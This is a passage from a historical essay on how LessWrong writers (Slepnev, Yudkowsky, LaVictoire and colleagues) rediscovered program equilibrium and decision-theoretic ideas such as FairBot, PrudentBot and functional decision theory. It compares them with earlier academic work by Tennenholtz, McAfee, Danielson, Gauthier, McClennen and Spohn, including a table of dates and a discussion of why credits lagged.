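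His readers raised several other points that academics had already discussed. One objected that this was not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a trusted third party has to guarantee that each program will run the code it shows. Slepnev agreed that it was a different game, but said it might describe real agents better, since they usually know something about each other. Another reader noticed, as Howard had, that an extra comment inside the prefix would stop two equivalent programs from cooperating. Slepnev thought authors could avoid this by choosing the alphabetically first prefix, which each would expect the others to choose. The same reader pointed out that once programs can randomize, their authors also have to agree on how to divide the gains, a problem that Tennenholtz's theorem leaves open.

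Slepnev described a second tournament, in which programs can't read each other but can run a perfect simulator and draw random numbers. He asked whether any program could do better there than one that always defects, and saw that the simulations would have to stop eventually. Oesterheld's 2019 simulating program solves this kind of problem.

### The discovery of program equilibrium

By 2012 Slepnev had moved on from comparing texts to searching for proofs, and had described the program now called FairBot. That year he reported, in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*, that he had "accidentally found out" about the academic work a month earlier. He listed three papers:

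- Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) contained the basic idea of programs that cooperate after inspecting each other's code.
- Fortnow's paper on computation time included, among other things, a counterpart to a method that Benja Fallenstein had proposed on LessWrong for coordinating random choices.
- *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, extended the idea from functions that a computer can calculate to a wider class that one can define.

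Slepnev thought that cooperation through Löb's theorem and the later formal models of updateless decision theory were still original, but said he might easily be wrong. The episode had given him "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia". His list went back only to 2004, so it still left out McAfee and J. V. Howard.

One reader asked Slepnev whether he had failed to search or had searched badly. He replied, "I looked but didn't use the right keywords." Patrick LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician, had also searched at Slepnev's request and found nothing. As far as Slepnev could remember, he had found Fortnow's paper while looking for work on decisions with limited computing time.

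Some readers drew practical lessons from this. One thought that graduate school is useful partly because students learn from colleagues which terms and authors to look for. Another advised reading papers for their discussion of earlier work as well as their results. Others blamed the forum's low opinion of academics, which they traced to Yudkowsky. A reader who had skimmed hundreds of psychology papers that year thought that opinion was fair, at least for psychology.

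Readers also felt differently about discovering that someone else had had their idea first. One was "surprised and angered" to find his own idea in an essay on Buddhist philosophy. Another said such discoveries pleased him because they vindicated him and made him feel that he and the earlier author were "research buddies across time".

### Muehlhauser's list and its correction

On 14 September 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, took up the wider problem in *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia* (Muehlhauser 2012). He matched parts of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, with earlier academic work. He thought Yudkowsky's sparse citations and preference for working out much of philosophy on his own made the essays look more original and LessWrong's views more eccentric than they were, and left readers with no easy way to find the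 related literature. But he doubted that Yudkowsky should have spent his own time tracking down references.

Muehlhauser believed that Yudkowsky had not encountered the academic versions of some ideas, including timeless decision theory. He wrote that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had "previously discovered" its decision algorithm as a variant of causal decision theory, in work published from 2003 onwards. Muehlhauser identified three features that the two theories share. Both add a node to a causal graph to represent the agent's decision process, which Spohn called an intention node and Yudkowsky a logical node. Both intervene on that node by cutting it off from its causes, and then select the value of the node that gives the highest expected utility.

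A commenter agreed that the theories looked very similar but pointed to an important difference. According to the commenter, Spohn didn't think of a decision as the output of an algorithm that could run in several places, so he had no good argument when he tried in 2003 to defend cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. An intention node represents one agent's decision. To connect the decisions of two players who have never met, as Yudkowsky wanted to, a theory also needs to represent what those decisions have in common.

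The same commenter corrected Muehlhauser on program equilibrium, writing that the academic work under that name matched Slepnev's first approach to AI cooperation, not Yudkowsky's. Slepnev had devised that approach partly because he was dissatisfied with Yudkowsky's, though his later work with Löb's theorem was closer to Yudkowsky's idea. Muehlhauser answered, "Fixed, thanks," and added that he hadn't looked very hard and had listed only connections he already knew about. His list no longer mentions program equilibrium.

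A causal decision theorist can recommend submitting a self-recognizing program but doesn't accept Yudkowsky's reason for cooperating with a twin. Tennenholtz had therefore anticipated Slepnev's program but not timeless decision theory.

### The credits in the 2014 paper

LaVictoire, whose search had failed, became the first author of the paper that credited the earlier work. He, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and three others developed it from a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held in Berkeley in April 2013. They opened with Rapoport's argument from symmetry, as J. V. Howard had restated it, and named Hofstadter as the source of the word "superrationality". They credited Binmore with the idea of players who exchange Gödel numbers, and McAfee and Howard with independently finding the self-recognizing program. They wrote that Tennenholtz had "reproduced this result" in 2004.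 Another version of the paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), also cites Anderlini's and Canning's work on the limits of rational machines.

LaVictoire and colleagues said they were motivated by philosophical alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory, and cited Drescher. They did not claim to have started from the game theorists' work. They credited Slepnev with the proof that two FairBots cooperate.

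"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" omits at least one close predecessor, Danielson, from its references. Its FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot fixes this by cooperating only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. These are essentially the two tests that Danielson gave his reciprocal cooperator in 1992, and FairBot resembles his conditional cooperator.

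PrudentBot was still an advance, because Danielson's programs could loop forever while trying to predict each other. When PrudentBot meets FairBot, it has to prove that FairBot would defect against a constant defector. FairBot defects if it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate, and no such proof exists as long as arithmetic is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this second test in a slightly stronger system, which assumes that the first system is consistent.

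Danielson and Gauthier had also already argued about whether to exploit unconditional cooperators. LaVictoire and colleagues defended doing so with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so it can be described as a player that always cooperates. Hardly anyone would infect their friends to repay it, so not everything that "cooperates" deserves cooperation in return. The example doesn't answer Gauthier's complaint that a player who exploits trusting *people* is a moral monster. LaVictoire and colleagues granted that someone who cared about viruses as much as about friends would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

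### Gauthier, McClennen and the theories of binding

McClennen's case is different because Yudkowsky discussed his 1985 paper in 2010, but that credit then lapsed. The reference list of the 2017 paper on functional decision theory includes him only as an editor of the volume containing Gibbard and Harper's article. McClennen's 1990 book later came up in the discussion of Soto's 2024 post on updateless choice, where it helped clarify what resolute and updateless agents have in common.

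The earliest citation of Gauthier found in this literature is also from 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that many people had explored "ideas reminiscent of FDT", and named Spohn, Meacham, Yudkowsky, Dai, Drescher and Gauthier. They separately acknowledged James Joyce, whose mathematical framework they borrowed even though he defends causal decision theory.

Of Gauthier's work, they cited only the 1994 article in which he withdrew his defence of deterrence. His earlier theory was closer to theirs on threats. An agent following functional decision theory refuses to pay a blackmailer even after the letter has arrived. Gauthier's 1986 principle supports refusing, whereas by his 1994 test the agent should pay.

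Yudkowsky and Soares attributed the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem to Drescher. Gibbard and Harper had described such a version in 1978, in an article that Yudkowsky and Soares cite for other purposes. However, the exact rule that Yudkowsky and Soares use for the predictor does come from Drescher.

Two examples near the end of their paper also have a longer history than its references suggest. In one, ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. Functional agents vote because each knows that the others will reason as she does. This is the argument from symmetry, which Howard had compared to a citizen's reason for voting. The paper cites neither him nor Hofstadter.

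In the other example, a woman values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a session at the gym at $1,000. A causal agent skips every session, because going today won't make her later selves go. A functional agent sees that she will face the same decision next week and assumes she will decide it the same way, so she goes. McClennen had described this kind of cooperation between a person's present and future selves in 1990. But his resolute chooser keeps to a plan, whereas the functional agent treats her later selves like the other players in Hofstadter's games.

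In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) called "policy selection" one of "two recent insights into decision theory". Decades earlier, McClennen had already defended choosing a whole plan and sticking to it. Dai's contribution was to apply this idea to agents facing predictors that respond to the whole policy, without relying on the agent's having resolved on a plan beforehand.

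Academic critics of functional decision theory did not concentrate on these omissions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz wrote that he had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but that the editors rejected it because it had already been through one round and still had serious problems. He published his report partly to explain why the theory was having a hard time in academic philosophy. He knew the nearest precedents, and discussed Spohn's defence of one-boxing and Fisher's disposition-based theory in his essay on binding. William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* after Carl Shulman suggested a quick way to understand why some rationalists and academic decision theorists disagreed. He apologized that the note was "lacking in appropriate references".

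### The dates compared

The last column gives the earliest citation found in the work of the rationalist decision theorists. Earlier ones may exist, especially in forum comments.

| Idea | Early academic statement | Rationalist restatement | Earliest citation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational players in the same position choose alike | Rapoport, 1966 | Yudkowsky, 2009–10 | Hofstadter in 2010, Rapoport in 2014 |
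| It is rational to act on a rational disposition | Gauthier, 1984 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017 | Gauthier's 1994 article in 2017 |
| A program cooperates with its own text | McAfee, 1984 | Slepnev, 2009 | Tennenholtz in 2012, McAfee and J. V. Howard in 2014 |
| An agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start | McClennen, 1985 | Dai, 2009 | McClennen's 1985 paper in 2010 |
| A program cooperates only where it must to gain cooperation | Danielson, 1992 | LaVictoire and colleagues, 2014 | None |
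| The process of deciding is a node in a causal graph | Spohn, 2003 | Yudkowsky, 2009–10 | Spohn in 2012 |
| An agent does what she would have bound herself to do | Meacham, 2010 | Dai, 2009 | Meacham in 2017 |

The order is reversed in the last row, because Dai posted his theory the year before Meacham's article appeared in print. Some of the restatements are also inexact. For example, Gauthier evaluated dispositions, while Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate the output of a decision function.

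In 2009, before Yudkowsky had posted his sketch, a LessWrong reader asked whether Parfit's hitchhiker was essentially the same as Kavka's toxin puzzle. So at least one member of the forum knew the bargaining literature's best-known puzzle about intentions from the beginning, even though Kavka does not appear in the formal papers.

### Why the links took so long

Differences in vocabulary explain Slepnev's case best. He and LaVictoire were looking for "quining cooperation", but economists and computer scientists called the idea "program equilibrium". McAfee's version was even harder to find, since he never published it.

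This doesn't explain the neglect of Gauthier, whose early account of constrained maximization was in the same collection as the McClennen paper that Yudkowsky cited. But Gauthier was writing moral philosophy, which a reader looking for a formal decision procedure might not have thought relevant. Yudkowsky's indifference to academic opinion probably played a part too.

Some of his readers also ignored academic decision theorists, most of whom take both boxes, for that very reason. In the comments on Muehlhauser's list, one reader said he would rather go by the majority of informed people who have an IQ above 130 "And Also One-Boxes in Newcomb's Dilemma". Someone who chose authorities this way wouldn't learn much from the opposing side, but he could still have found allies in Gauthier, Spohn and Meacham, who had all offered reasons for taking one box.

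Academics also overlooked one another's work, and Slepnev was at least the fourth person to come up with the self-recognizing program. Nakayama had extended the idea to families of related programs in 2000, but LaVictoire and colleagues don't cite him when they discuss how a program might recognize more than exact copies of itself. By 2026 researchers largely shared a vocabulary. AXRP's *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, uses Tennenholtz's term and covers the proof-based approach as prior work.

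The reader who enjoyed being anticipated thought of it as "instant vindication". Rediscovery does give an idea some support, because people who reach it separately are less likely to have copied one another's mistakes. But the self-recognizing program needs no such support, since anyone can check the proof. Rediscovery would be more useful as evidence for claims that nobody can prove, such as that it is rational to act on a rational disposition. It is weaker evidence there, because the people who agreed on that claim had mostly started from the same few puzzles, and others who started from them reached the opposite view. Most of the defectors Hofstadter quoted had also reached the dominance argument independently, and he did not take that as evidence that they were right.
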